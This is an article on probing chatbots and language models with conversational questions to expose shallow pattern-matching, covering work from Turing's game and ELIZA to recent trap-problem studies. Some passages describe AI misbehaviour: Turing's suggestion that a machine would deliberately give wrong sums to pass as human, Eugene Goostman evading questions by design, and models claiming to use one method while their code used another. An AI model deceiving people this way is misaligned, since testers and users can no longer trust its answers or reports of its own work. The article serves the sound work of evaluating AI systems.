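# Testing language systems by conversation: questions that reveal shallow pattern-matching

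## Testing a machine by talking to it

A dialogue system is a computer program, such as a chatbot or voice assistant, that replies to people in ordinary language. Testing one by conversation means asking it questions and judging from its replies what it can do, without looking at its code. A reply can be grammatical, polite and on topic even when the system has matched only a few words of the question. Testers therefore need probes, which are questions or remarks to which a system that understands the matter would probably respond differently from one that doesn't.

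### Turing's game and the oral examination

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by conversation in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), before any program could have taken the test. He thought the question of whether machines can think was too meaningless to discuss, and replaced it with a game. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help, probably by telling the truth. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He predicted that in about fifty years machines would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. Some language models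 have since met this standard.

The interrogator may bring up any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the witness declines, claiming never to have been able to write poetry), a chess position and a sum. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, the witness takes about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is a hundred too low. The error may be deliberate, since Turing writes later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make mistakes on purpose because perfect arithmetic would give it away. Turing conceded that a machine might also lose because its thinking was very unlike a person's, since the game measures how well a machine passes for human.

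Another passage in the same paper comes closer to testing for understanding. Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor of surgery, had argued in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing answered that the viva voce, or oral examination, is already a version of the game without the second player, and that examiners use it to find out whether a candidate really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

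In Turing's example, the witness has written a sonnet whose first line compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well or better, and the witness says it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, so the witness needs a new reason and says that nobody wants to be compared to one. Next the examiner asks whether Mr Pickwick, the Dickens character, reminds the witness of Christmas. The witness gives a lukewarm yes, and the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and Pickwick would surely not mind the comparison. The witness replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

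A witness who had memorised a note on the poem might have had the remark about scansion ready. The second question removes scansion as a reason, and the third raises an objection based on two points the witness can hardly deny. To answer all three, the witness has to know about metre, what a comparison to winter suggests, and how people ordinarily use the phrase "a winter's day". Turing thought nobody could dismiss a machine that kept this up as "an easy contrivance", such as a recording of someone reading a sonnet. He wrote both parts himself, so the passage illustrates a way of examining and reports no result. The passage is now so famous that the training data of any system trained on large amounts of text very likely includes these questions and their answers, so an examiner today would need a different poem.

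### How ELIZA produced its replies

Sixteen years later, Joseph Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a conversational program he had built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which historians usually count as the first chatbot. Its best-known set of rules, the DOCTOR script, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly repeats the patient's remarks back to them. Weizenbaum printed the script in full, so a reader can trace a reply to the rule that produced it. The program's original code turned up among his papers in 2021, and Lane, Hay and colleagues got it running again in December 2024, as they describe in *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025).

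Suppose that a user types "You are very helpful", an example that Weizenbaum worked through himself.

1. The program scans the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in a list of keywords. It finds "you". During the same scan it swaps the first and second persons, so that the text becomes "I are very helpful".
2. Every keyword has a list of templates, called decomposition rules, which the program tries in order. The first one for "you" fits sentences containing "I remind you of", and fails. The next fits anything with "I are" in it. It cuts the sentence into four parts: whatever comes before (here nothing), "I", "are", and the remainder, "very helpful".
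3. The template that fitted has several reassembly rules attached, each of them a reply with a gap in it. The first is "What makes you think I am", followed by the fourth part. ELIZA prints "What makes you think I am very helpful".

The program also records which reassembly rule it has used, so the next sentence of the same form gets the next reply on the list (for example, "Does it please you to believe I am"). When the list runs out, it starts again from the top.

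These steps don't depend on what "very helpful" means. Weizenbaum made the point with a sentence of the form "I am BLAH", which a similar rule turns into a question about how long the user has been BLAH, whatever BLAH is. If a user types "You are the capital of Peru" into a freshly started ELIZA, the same three steps produce "What makes you think I am the capital of Peru".

If a sentence contains several keywords, the program responds to the one with the highest rank. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranks "I", so the program can answer "Who in particular are you thinking of". The shrewdness of that reply comes from Weizenbaum, who had noticed that people who talk about everybody often have one particular person in mind, and who ranked the keywords accordingly.

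When the program finds no keyword, it usually falls back on a stock reply such as "Please go on" or "I am not sure I understand you fully". Occasionally it instead reuses something the user typed earlier, which can read like a therapist's insight. Near the end of the dialogue that Weizenbaum published, the user types the single word "Bullies", and ELIZA replies with a question about whether that has "anything to do with the fact that your boyfriend made you come here". "Bullies" matched no keyword, so the program took a sentence about "my boyfriend" that the user had typed many lines earlier and rephrased it as a question. It had stored that sentence because "my" was the one keyword whose sentences it saved for later.

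The dialogue probably makes ELIZA look slightly better than it was at its best. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) compares several versions of the dialogue, in which the user's lines differ, and reports hand-edited records in the archive that indicate someone tidied the text before publication.

### The ELIZA effect

People took the program far more seriously than its rules justified. Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, though he gave no count of them. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months and knew what it was, typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. The usual definition of this ELIZA effect comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote in 1995 that people "read far more understanding than is warranted" into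 words that a computer has strung together.

The secretary's request is weak evidence, because it is a single anecdote and people can want to be alone with a program without believing that it understands them, just as they like to write their diaries in private. Readers can check a better argument on themselves. If you told a psychiatrist that you went for a long boat ride and the reply was "Tell me about boats", you would assume that the psychiatrist had some purpose in asking, not that he or she had never heard of boats. Weizenbaum chose the therapist's role because it is one of the few in which a speaker can pose as knowing almost nothing about the world. The person at the keyboard supplies the knowledge and purpose in such a conversation.

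*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that reading meaning into ELIZA's replies is normal, because people constantly interpret what they hear and could not follow any conversation otherwise. Weizenbaum later compared the illusion to cocktail-party talk, in which somebody who hasn't really followed a remark still finds a suitable reply, and the conversation carries on for quite a while. Even in serious discussion, he said, nobody can test understanding to the limit. The sociologist Sherry Turkle noticed that many users of ELIZA went further and avoided questions they knew would confuse it, which are the questions a tester has to ask.

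Weizenbaum also suggested judging a listener by whether he can draw valid conclusions from what he is told, which is a better criterion than whether he can keep the conversation going. ELIZA could not draw such conclusions because it discarded almost everything the user typed. A good test is Weizenbaum's example of a user who types "I am not married" and, shortly afterwards, "My wife is ill". Following the published script, a newly started ELIZA answers the first with "Is it because you are not married that you came to me" and the second with "Tell me more about your family". Each reply suits the sentence it answers, but a person who was listening would have wondered about the wife. Weizenbaum hoped that a later version might infer that the user was widowed or divorced, or simply confused.

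### What a language model does differently

Most chatbots people use today run on language models, which have no written script. Developers start with a neural network, in effect a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers. They give it an enormous amount of text and have it repeatedly predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly so that the tokens that really came next would have received a higher probability. To write, the finished model predicts a token, adds it to the text and predicts the next.

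In a second stage of training, people or other programs score the model's answers to requests, and further adjustments make high-scoring answers more likely. After only the first stage, a model might follow a question with more questions, as many web pages do, but after the second it usually answers.

Before each reply, the model also processes the whole conversation so far, including its own answers, up to a length limit. When the sick wife comes up, "I am not married" is still in the model's input.

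Writers disagree about how much these differences matter. Shrager puts language models closer to ELIZA than to the older programs that represented meanings explicitly. In his view, training has written the script in place of an author, and the only meaning in it lies in relations between words. He also wrote that the models get as lost as ELIZA when a conversation changes direction or refers back to something earlier, but current models routinely handle both. In Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* (2026), Herbert Lin, who studies new technologies at Stanford, likens the comparison with ELIZA to calling a 747 similar to the Wright brothers' plane. Lin seems closer to the truth about ability, but greater ability does not show whether a particular answer rests on understanding the question. With ELIZA, one can settle that by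 reading the script. Researchers can so far interpret only parts of a large model's internal workings, so much of the evidence has to come from its replies.

Fluency is poor evidence that a machine understands a conversation. In 1966, ELIZA could look fluent by returning the user's own words with a stock phrase in front. Its range was narrow, though, and it met plain questions about the world with a therapist's evasions. A program that could write smoothly about bridges, tax law and sonnets would have been hard to explain by any simple trick. A language model writes smoothly about all of them because smooth text is what its training rewards most directly, and it writes just as smoothly when its answer misses the point of the question. Human feedback can make this worse, since hurried raters judge tone more easily than truth. Present-day models get far more right than their predecessors did,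 but the polish of an answer hardly helps a tester tell whether it is correct.

Most useful probes are of three kinds. The tester can ask a follow-up question about what the system just said, as Turing's examiner did, so that the right answer depends on the previous one. The tester can also ask the system to explain a word and then use it, which shows whether it can apply a word it has defined correctly. Finally, the tester can check for contradictions by disputing an answer, asking a question that assumes something false, or asking the same question in different words.

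## What shallow pattern-matching is, and which questions can reveal it

All of these probes test for shallow pattern-matching, which means answering from surface features of the wording in a way that fails when the wording stays familiar but the right answer changes. For example, an old riddle asks whether a kilogram of steel weighs more than a kilogram of feathers, and the answer is that they weigh the same. If the tester instead asks about one kilogram of steel and two kilograms of feathers, the feathers weigh more. A system that still answers "they weigh the same" has recognised the steel and the feathers but ignored the changed quantity.

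The tester can also change a word that should make no difference, such as "steel" to "brass". A competent system changes its answer when the problem changes and keeps it when only irrelevant details change. A system can be shallow about riddles and competent about tax law, so "shallow pattern-matching" describes how a system handles a particular kind of question, not the system as a whole.

A system can also answer wrongly because it lacks a fact, such as the population of a small town. It usually does better once the tester supplies the fact, but in the riddle the system already had every fact it needed. Other errors are careless and tend to disappear when the tester asks again, while a shallow system makes the same mistake each time. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a tester should repeat the question in several fresh conversations before deciding what caused the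 error.

A memorised answer is a stored copy of some text. It may fail as soon as the tester rephrases the question, whereas a shallow system can handle a lot of rephrasing if the usual keywords are there. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, but Lin (2026) warns in *Six misconceptions about large language models* against treating everything they write as copied, because training does not give a model a table of finished replies.

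Shallow pattern-matching is also different from a lack of consciousness. A tired student is conscious but can still answer an exam question by spotting a keyword, and a machine without any experiences might work through the same question properly. Lin recommends asking which tasks a system can reliably perform, and not treating fluent style as evidence of beliefs or desires. Conversational probes can help identify the tasks a system performs reliably.

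### Block's lookup table

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, presents a well-known argument that no conversation, however searching, can prove that a machine thinks. Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people.

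1. A person can type only so much in an hour, using a limited stock of letters. The number of possible hour-long conversations is therefore finite, though enormous.
2. In some of those conversations, everything that one of the two parties types is sensible. A large and clever team with a very large grant could in principle list them all. To make the replies convincing, the team might write down what one particular person would say, such as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha.
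3. A very simple machine could store the list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the interrogator answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.
4. For an hour, this machine would reply sensibly to anything at all. It therefore has the capacity that is supposed to amount to intelligence.
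5. The machine nevertheless has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the team did all the thinking before the conversation began.

Block concluded that sensible answers are not enough, and that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces them.

People are most likely to dispute the fifth step, which Block defended with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with white against one and black against the other, and holds his own brilliantly by copying each grandmaster's moves against the other. Nobody who knew this would credit Jones with the play. Block accepted that a machine built by people could be intelligent. If programmers gave it general ways of learning and solving problems, he thought, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is.

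The obvious objection is that such a table could not exist. Block did the arithmetic himself. Suppose there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation takes about a hundred of them. That makes 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations. The team could save space by arranging them as a tree, with one stored reply to each thing the interrogator might say. But on the same figures, the tree would have 10<sup>90</sup> branches after six of the interrogator's remarks, which is more than the usual estimate of about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe.

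Block answered that his machine only has to be logically possible, since he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That seems right, but a tester wants to know about machines that somebody could build. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) grants Block's point but argues that, on very weak assumptions about what can physically exist, a machine that passes a proper Turing test cannot have done it by looking up stored conversations. The proof is statistical rather than logical, much as a long run of correct predictions can rule out luck for all practical purposes. Shieber claims only to have answered Block, and leaves open whether other arguments against the test succeed.

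The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a different repair in 1978, in response to an early version of Block's paper. He would count a system as intelligent if it responds sensibly without needing resources that multiply at every step, which excludes the table. Block replied that this concedes his point, because it adds a condition about what happens inside the machine. Block has the stronger argument about how to define intelligence. But a tester can sometimes learn what happens inside the machine through conversation alone, by asking for more than any store of ready-made answers could hold.

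A partial table is a more realistic worry. Block pointed out that people in a long test misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine might do as well as most of them with a fairly small set of stored conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's. Such a machine would do best against an interrogator who asks common questions. Language models aren't tables, but their training data includes popular questions and their answers many times. Shieber's argument rules out a machine that has memorised every conversation, but it doesn't rule out one with shortcuts that work on the usual questions.

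### Dennett's quick-probe assumption

No tester can ask every question, so every test by conversation relies on a sample. Dennett discussed what justifies this in his 1985 chapter "Can Machines Think?". His "quick-probe assumption" is that nothing could win Turing's game without also being able to do any number of other intelligent things. If this is true, a few unrestricted questions can stand in for all the others. Dennett thought it was, and called the test "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking" (quoted in Shieber).

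The case for the assumption is that good questions draw on many abilities at once. Dennett discussed asking a machine to explain a joke. Explaining one requires knowing what a listener would expect, how the punchline changes that expectation, and often a good deal about the people the joke is about. The interrogator can choose any joke, including a new one. A programmer could never prepare for each one separately, so the practical way to build a machine that passes is to give it the general abilities.

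According to Oscar Firschein's *Turing Tests* (1986), a summary posted to an early internet discussion group, Dennett held that the Turing test is strong if it is unrestricted and the interrogator uses it well, but complained that weakened versions were everywhere. An interrogator who avoids awkward questions, as many of ELIZA's users did, learns little from even an unrestricted conversation.

Dennett's confidence was reasonable for the programs of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reports that fairly unsubtle questions easily exposed the chatbots entered in the 1990s for the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on Turing's game. But the assumption depends on what kinds of machine exist, so it needs checking again when a new kind appears. Almost any question its programmer had not thought of could expose an old chatbot, whereas a question put to a language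 model may seem original to the interrogator and still have appeared on hundreds of web pages.

### People match patterns too

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) argues that small changes of wording trip people up in the same way that often leads critics to call language models "mere pattern-matchers". Studdiford and Lupyan gave 142 people and 46 language models short problems about everyday events, drawn from a set of 433, and asked which of two endings was more likely. When the soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, people and models both answer correctly that the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table instead, it should get colder, but both groups often answered "warmer".

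People showed this failure here, which is the one that defines shallow pattern-matching. They got 71% of the problems right on average, while DeepSeek-R1 got 90% and GPT-5.2 got 87%. The model whose mistakes most resembled people's was Gemma-4-12b, a small Google model that got 61%.

Changes that should have made no difference also affected people's answers. When a cup of coffee stood on the table while Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people correctly said the coffee would get colder, but when a stew stood there instead, fewer than 1% said it would get colder.

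To check whether people had made mistakes because they weren't paying attention, Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group of 70 and later repeated the problems that each person had got wrong. People tended to make the same mistake again and wrote justifications for it. The researchers also examined the models' attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Some heads responded mainly to the particular objects in a problem, and others to its structure, such as whether Ali is north or south of something. Switching off the object heads reduced the resemblance between the models' answers and people's far more than switching off the structure heads did.

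The stew result probably makes people look worse at reasoning than they are. Guessing between two endings would give 50%, so a score below 1% means that nearly everybody read the problem the same way. They most likely assumed that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew, which is a sensible guess about why anyone would mention the stove. Errors about compass directions are harder to excuse. If a painting is north of Ali and Ali turns around, the painting is still north of Ali, yet people got only 58% of such problems right. They got 64% right when the problems used faraway places such as Milwaukee instead of nearby objects.

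The study gives good reason not to conclude much from a single mistake. Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. People who fail the soup problem surely know how stoves work, and Studdiford and Lupyan add that people can step back and see that they have made such a mistake.

The idea of shallow pattern-matching is still useful despite this objection. Patterns can be as superficial as two words that often occur together or as abstract as the rule that heat has to reach the soup to warm it. A system that relies on abstract patterns will still be right when the soup is moved to the table. People often rely on superficial patterns too, so a tester has to find out how well competent people answer a question before counting a wrong answer against a machine.

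### What makes a question diagnostic

A question is diagnostic if a competent system and a shallow one would probably answer it differently. Competent people must be able to answer it. Many competent systems will also fail a trick question that most people get wrong, so the tester can't use it to distinguish them from shallow ones. The question's wording also must not give the answer away. If someone asks whether a dropped wine glass would break, the words "dropped", "glass" and "break" occur together so often that a system could say yes without considering the fall.

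Finally, nobody should have prepared the system for the question. The forum post *The flawed Turing test* compares the problem to a school inspector who always asks about the same few subjects. The pupils answer superbly because the whole school has spent three years studying nothing else. They do know something about those subjects, but their answers are weak evidence of their general education. Language models can be prepared this way by accident through contamination, when their training data includes test questions or close copies of them.

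Questions vary in how well they meet these conditions, and a little arithmetic shows how much that matters. Suppose a tester asks a system to name something in a kitchen that would break if it fell on the floor, and the system says "a wine glass". In this invented example, competent systems answer the question acceptably 95% of the time, and shallow ones 60% of the time, because glasses and breaking go together in so many texts. The likelihood ratio says how much more probable a response is from a competent system than from a shallow one. For a pass on this question it is

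0.95 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 1.6.

The tester then asks whether the glass would still break if it landed on a thick pile of towels. Competent systems again pass 95% of the time, by saying that it would probably survive. Most shallow systems see the same familiar words and say that it would break, so only 15% of them pass. A pass on the follow-up question has a likelihood ratio of

0.95 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 6.3.

To combine the two results, the tester multiplies the starting odds by each ratio. If the system was as likely to be competent as shallow, the odds start at 1 to 1. The first pass raises them to 1.6 to 1, or about a 61% chance that the system is competent. The pass on the follow-up question raises them to about 10 to 1, or 91%, and accounts for nearly all of the increase.

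| Result | Competent systems | Shallow systems | Chance that the system is competent, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the opening question | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| Then passes the follow-up | 95% | 15% | 91% |
| Fails the opening question | 5% | 40% | 11% |

A tester can therefore learn a lot when a system fails an easy question, but little when it passes. The starting odds also matter. If only one in ten systems of this type is competent, the same two passes raise the chance that the tested system is competent to just 53%.

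The 91% also assumes that the pass rates for the follow-up hold among systems that have already passed the opening question. Suppose the shallow systems that passed had learnt from a web page about dropped glasses that also mentioned soft landings. They might then pass the follow-up 60% of the time instead of 15%, which would lower the 91% to about 71%. A second question therefore adds little when the same shortcut can answer both.

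In real tests, testers don't know these percentages in advance. They can estimate the first column by trying the questions on people, but the second is harder to estimate because they would need a collection of systems already known to be shallow. The example is most useful for comparing questions, and the better ones are those that shallow systems rarely get right. Keystones, which are small sets of questions that only someone who understands a concept would answer correctly, have the same aim.

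### How language models overcame the Winograd schemas

The computer scientist Hector Levesque tried to build these conditions into the form of the question itself. In 2010 he proposed a test made of sentence pairs, which he called Winograd schemas after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. The best-known pair is about packing:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
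- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

The system has to say what "it" refers to, which is the trophy in the sentence with "large" and the suitcase in the one with "small". Only that word differs, so any clue in the rest of the sentence points to the same answer both times and must be wrong once. For example, the rule that a pronoun refers to the thing mentioned last would choose the suitcase in both sentences. The organisers planned to use one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so this rule would score 50% on average, the same as guessing.

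Levesque also excluded pairs in which the changed word gives the answer away. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples. In one, some women stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", and pills can't be pregnant. In the other, a racecar zoomed past a school bus because it was going so "fast" or so "slow", and "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. The sentences also had to be so natural that a reader would hardly notice the ambiguity, which made them difficult to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the collection, managed about three pairs an hour, and the standard set contains only 285 sentences.

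Even so, a hundred sentences were enough for the set's main purpose, which was to tell people from programs. People scored around 95%, and the programs of 2011 scored little better than 50%. At the only contest, in 2016, six programs tried 60 related pronoun problems taken mostly from existing books and articles, and the best got 58%. Most of the others had been built around the published examples and did no better than chance on new ones.

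Then the scores rose quickly. The first result above chance on the full set was 57.1% in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). A language model reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another, with extra training on similar problems, reached 90.1% that November.

Some schemas were weaker than they looked, which is part of the explanation. Simple word associations gave the answer in 37 (13.6%) of the 273 sentences that most researchers used. In one, a tree has crashed through the roof of a house, and the system has to work out what the owner must now get repaired. Repairs are associated more with roofs than with trees. The sentences had also been on the web for years. Kocijan and colleagues cite experiments by Elazar and others, who found that scores dropped significantly when they tightened the scoring and corrected for leftover clues and the effects of training.

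A simple way to score more strictly would be to give credit only when a system gets both sentences of a pair right. A program that ignores the changed word would then score zero instead of 50%, and one that guesses would score 25%.

In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, known for his definition of the ELIZA effect, wrote to Davis that the challenge would lead engineers to develop clever tricks for one narrow type of sentence. Ed Hovy predicted that a smart graduate student would crack it. Vid Kocijan, the paper's first author, was the student whose system scored 72.5%. He and his co-authors, two of whom helped develop the challenge, accept that Hofstadter was right and that solving the schemas did not demonstrate common sense.

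They had assumed that because people use knowledge of the world to work out what "it" refers to, a machine would have to as well. They were wrong about the test, but that doesn't show that language models could never acquire the knowledge. Many of Studdiford and Lupyan's problems also differ from each other by a single word, and the best models now do better on them than people. But a score of 90% in 2019 was much weaker evidence of common sense than the same score would have been in 2011, before anyone had trained a system for the task.

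Charles Ortiz, another researcher, suggested in 2013 that systems should have to explain their choices. The organisers decided against it because they had no clear way to mark the explanations, and Kocijan and colleagues think this may have hastened the defeat. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but they let a system be right for the wrong reason. Kocijan and colleagues propose alternatives, including interactive questioning, in which the tester can respond to a system's answers to find out how far its understanding goes.

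## Follow-up questions

Kocijan and colleagues recommend interactive questioning, which relies on follow-up questions. These are harder to prepare for than opening questions because the right answer depends on what the system has just said. A follow-up appears on the web only if someone else received the same answer and asked the same thing about it. Programmers who write scripts have a similar difficulty because the number of replies they need multiplies at every turn, as in Block's table.

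### Reasons, details and changed conditions

Suppose a tester asks what could hold a heavy door open. One system suggests a brick and another a rubber wedge, and both are good answers. The tester can then ask for the reason, refer back to a detail or change one condition.

| Follow-up question | Right answer after "a brick" | Right answer after "a rubber wedge" |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the reason: "Why would that work?" | It is too heavy for the door to push along | It jams between the door and the floor |
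| Referring back to a detail: "Would the thing you suggested fit in my shirt pocket?" | No | Probably |
| Changing one condition: "What if there were a five-centimetre gap under the door?" | It would still work | It would probably slip through the gap |

Asking for the reason tests whether the system can connect its answer to the facts that make it right. It is the easiest of these questions to bluff, since "it's practical and easy to find" fits almost any object. Even a good reason may have been thought up after the answer, since the people in Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment wrote justifications for their wrong answers too. The tester can check a reason by turning it into another question. If a system says a brick works because it is heavy, the tester can ask whether a hollow plastic brick would work, and the system should say no.

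A follow-up question that refers back to a detail tests whether the system connects the question to particular earlier words. Most language models can repeat a detail, so the question is more useful if the system has to use the detail, for example to judge whether a wedge mentioned earlier would fit in a pocket.

Changing one condition, such as having the wine glass land on towels instead of the bare floor, tests whether the answer depends on the facts of the case. An occasional irrelevant change, such as the colour of the door, exposes a system that revises its answer after every change. "Are you sure?" can follow any answer, so it tests only whether the system keeps its answer when somebody doubts it.

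### How Eugene Goostman avoided questions

In June 2014 the chatbot Eugene Goostman convinced 10 of the 30 judges at a London contest that it was human. According to Communications of the ACM, Kevin Warwick, a professor at the University of Reading, announced that it had passed the Turing test because it had fooled more than 30% of them. Turing had predicted such a figure but never made it a pass mark. The programmers presented Goostman as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine, which could explain odd English and gaps in its knowledge.

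The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published his exchange with a public version of the program in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*. He asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest is bigger. Goostman replied that it couldn't choose right now, and that it had forgotten to ask where he was from. When Aaronson asked how many legs a camel has, it said "something between 2 and 4", suggested three, and added that it still didn't know what he did for a living. It said a millipede has two legs, though Chernobyl mutants might have five. Aaronson then asked for a straightforward answer to how many legs an ant has, and it repeated its guess about the camel word for word. The program had probably recognised "how many legs" and ignored the animal.

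Goostman did better when Aaronson asked whether it demonstrated anything that ELIZA had not. It called ELIZA a breakthrough and the later chatbots weak parodies. A judge who stopped there might have thought it had an opinion. But when Aaronson remarked that this was the first sensible thing it had said, the program answered "Did I really say so?", added that it must have forgotten, and asked about his job again. One of Aaronson's readers suspected that the programmers had expected a question about ELIZA and stored a reply, which would explain why the program couldn't discuss its answer further.

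Another reader, Ashley, asked for the square root of minus one. Goostman replied that it couldn't calculate, but that its guinea pig had tried and got an overflow. This is a rather good joke. Ashley then asked what the guinea pig was called and what an overflow was, and the program answered with a remark about guinea pigs campaigning for the right to vote. Ashley asked twice more. The program talked about a campaign against medical experiments and how talkative guinea pigs are, but never gave the name or explained what an overflow was. Each reply was about guinea pigs, much as ELIZA's replies suited the sentence they answered.

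According to Slate (2014), Goostman was designed to keep the judge from controlling the conversation, because it could use more ready-made text before time ran out when it set the subject. A judge who politely answered its questions about jobs and home towns used up time in a five-minute test.

A tester can treat an evasion as no answer, ask again more narrowly, and count a second evasion as a failure. One reader objected that real people also react to strange questions with confusion or annoyance. Aaronson replied that somebody who wants to prove he is human should engage with the interrogator's actual question. That seems fair if the tester has explained what the questions are for, as Aaronson did after the first three. Without an explanation, a witness might refuse to count an ant's legs only because the question seems silly.

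Aaronson's exchange shows that an interrogator needed little effort to expose the program once he stopped being polite. However, Aaronson knew he was talking to a program and set out to expose it, so his exchange is not evidence of how well an average judge would have done. Vladimir Veselov, one of Goostman's creators, agreed that the contest's conditions had made the program's task simpler.

Current language models answer questions about camels directly, so a tester will seldom see evasions as crude as these. A tester can still use another suggestion from Aaronson's readers, which is to type a nonsense word such as "fozzbizz" a few times, talk about something else, and later ask for a colour that begins with the word's second letter. "Orange" is a good answer, and a system can reach it only by going back to the word and using its second letter.

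### Changing the names in a famous puzzle

Researchers often ask a changed question in a new conversation instead of as a follow-up, so that the system's first answer can't influence its second. In *Testing the cognitive limits of large language models*, Perez-Cruz and Shin (2024) did this with GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, using a logic puzzle that had gone viral in 2015.

In the puzzle, Cheryl gives her friends Albert and Bernard a list of ten dates, one of which is her birthday. She tells Albert only the month and Bernard only the day. Albert says he doesn't know the birthday but is sure Bernard doesn't either. Bernard replies that he now knows it. Albert then says he knows it too.

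| Month in the original | Month in the changed version | Possible days in both |
|---|---|---|
| May | October | 15, 16, 19 |
| June | January | 17, 18 |
| July | April | 14, 16 |
| August | December | 14, 15, 17 |

1. The numbers 18 and 19 each appear only once, so Bernard would have known the birthday immediately if Cheryl had told him either of them. Albert is sure that this didn't happen. His month therefore can't be May or June.
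2. Bernard can now work out the date. He couldn't do so if his number were 14, which appears in both July and August. The remaining dates are 16 July, 15 August and 17 August.
3. Albert can now work it out as well, so his month can't be August, which still has two dates. The birthday is 16 July.

GPT-4 solved the original puzzle in all three attempts and explained the solution differently each time, with no sign of reciting it. Perez-Cruz and Shin then changed the names and the months but kept the days, so the same steps lead to 16 April. In its first attempt at this version, GPT-4 wrote that the birthday could not be in "May or June", which were no longer in the puzzle, and concluded that it was 17 December. The second attempt also mentioned May and June and gave a wrong answer. The third reached 16 April, but through faulty reasoning.

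The stray months are better evidence than the wrong answers, because a system could get a logic puzzle wrong for many reasons but is unlikely to bring up May and June unless it is following the familiar version. However, the changed puzzle was probably somewhat harder to read, because its new names are easy to confuse. *Online annex for "Testing the cognitive limits of large language models"* shows that Cheryl, Albert and Bernard became Jonnie, John and Jon. The researchers also tried each version only three times and did not explore whether asking GPT-4 to reason step by step would help.

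Perez-Cruz and Shin expected the flaw to disappear once their analysis entered the training data of later models. Their experiment tested GPT-4 and is a poor guide to present systems, which perform much better when only names or numbers change.

### Traps for the usual method

In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured that improvement before turning to harder changes. They took 436 textbook problems about the atmosphere and the environment and had language models write a short program to calculate each answer. They also made 1,730 versions with different numbers and 2,180 with different wording. They tested 16 configurations, each a model with extended reasoning turned on or off, and none did significantly worse on the changed versions. They could not have detected a loss of less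 than about two percentage points.

Next they built 67 traps, each from a different textbook problem, which they call its parent. Each trap changes one condition of its parent so that the usual method gives a wrong answer. For example, a trap might push a quantity outside the range in which a standard approximation holds. The researchers calculated the usual method's answer to each trap in advance, so they could tell whether a model had used that method or made some other mistake. The usual method's answers were wrong by at least 13%, and typically by 65%.

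A separate problem in the same study, about smoke spreading on a totally overcast night, illustrates the kind of mistake involved. On most nights the ground loses heat quickly and the air above it becomes stable, which slows the mixing of smoke. Thick cloud keeps the ground warmer, so the correct category for this night is "neutral". One model, DeepSeek-V4-pro, chose "stable", giving nighttime as the reason.

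Ran and colleagues counted only traps whose parent the same model had solved, to exclude mistakes that come from general weakness at physics. If a model solves 60 parents and fails 6 of the traps built from them, its failure rate is 10%. Across the nine configurations they tested on the traps, the rate ranged from 3% to 36%, and stronger models generally had lower rates. Turning on extended reasoning lowered the rate for every model.

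The 3% is probably too low, because GPT-5.5 proposed 62 of the 67 traps and was also tested on them, and the researchers kept a trap only if a leading model could solve it. Some traps still caught nearly all the configurations. In the clearest example of an approximation used outside its range, seven of the nine gave exactly the predicted wrong answer. Ran and colleagues conclude that even the best models lack the professional judgement to notice when a familiar method no longer applies. This fits the weaker models well, but it goes too far for a model that avoids almost all of the traps whose parent problems it can solve.

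The overcast-night problem also shows why testers should check the reasons a system gives. The problem required Turner's coefficients. GPT-5.5 and other strong models wrote that they had used them, but their programs used Briggs's coefficients instead. A tester who asked only for an explanation would have received a description of the correct method and missed that the models hadn't used it.

### Working out the rules of an invented world

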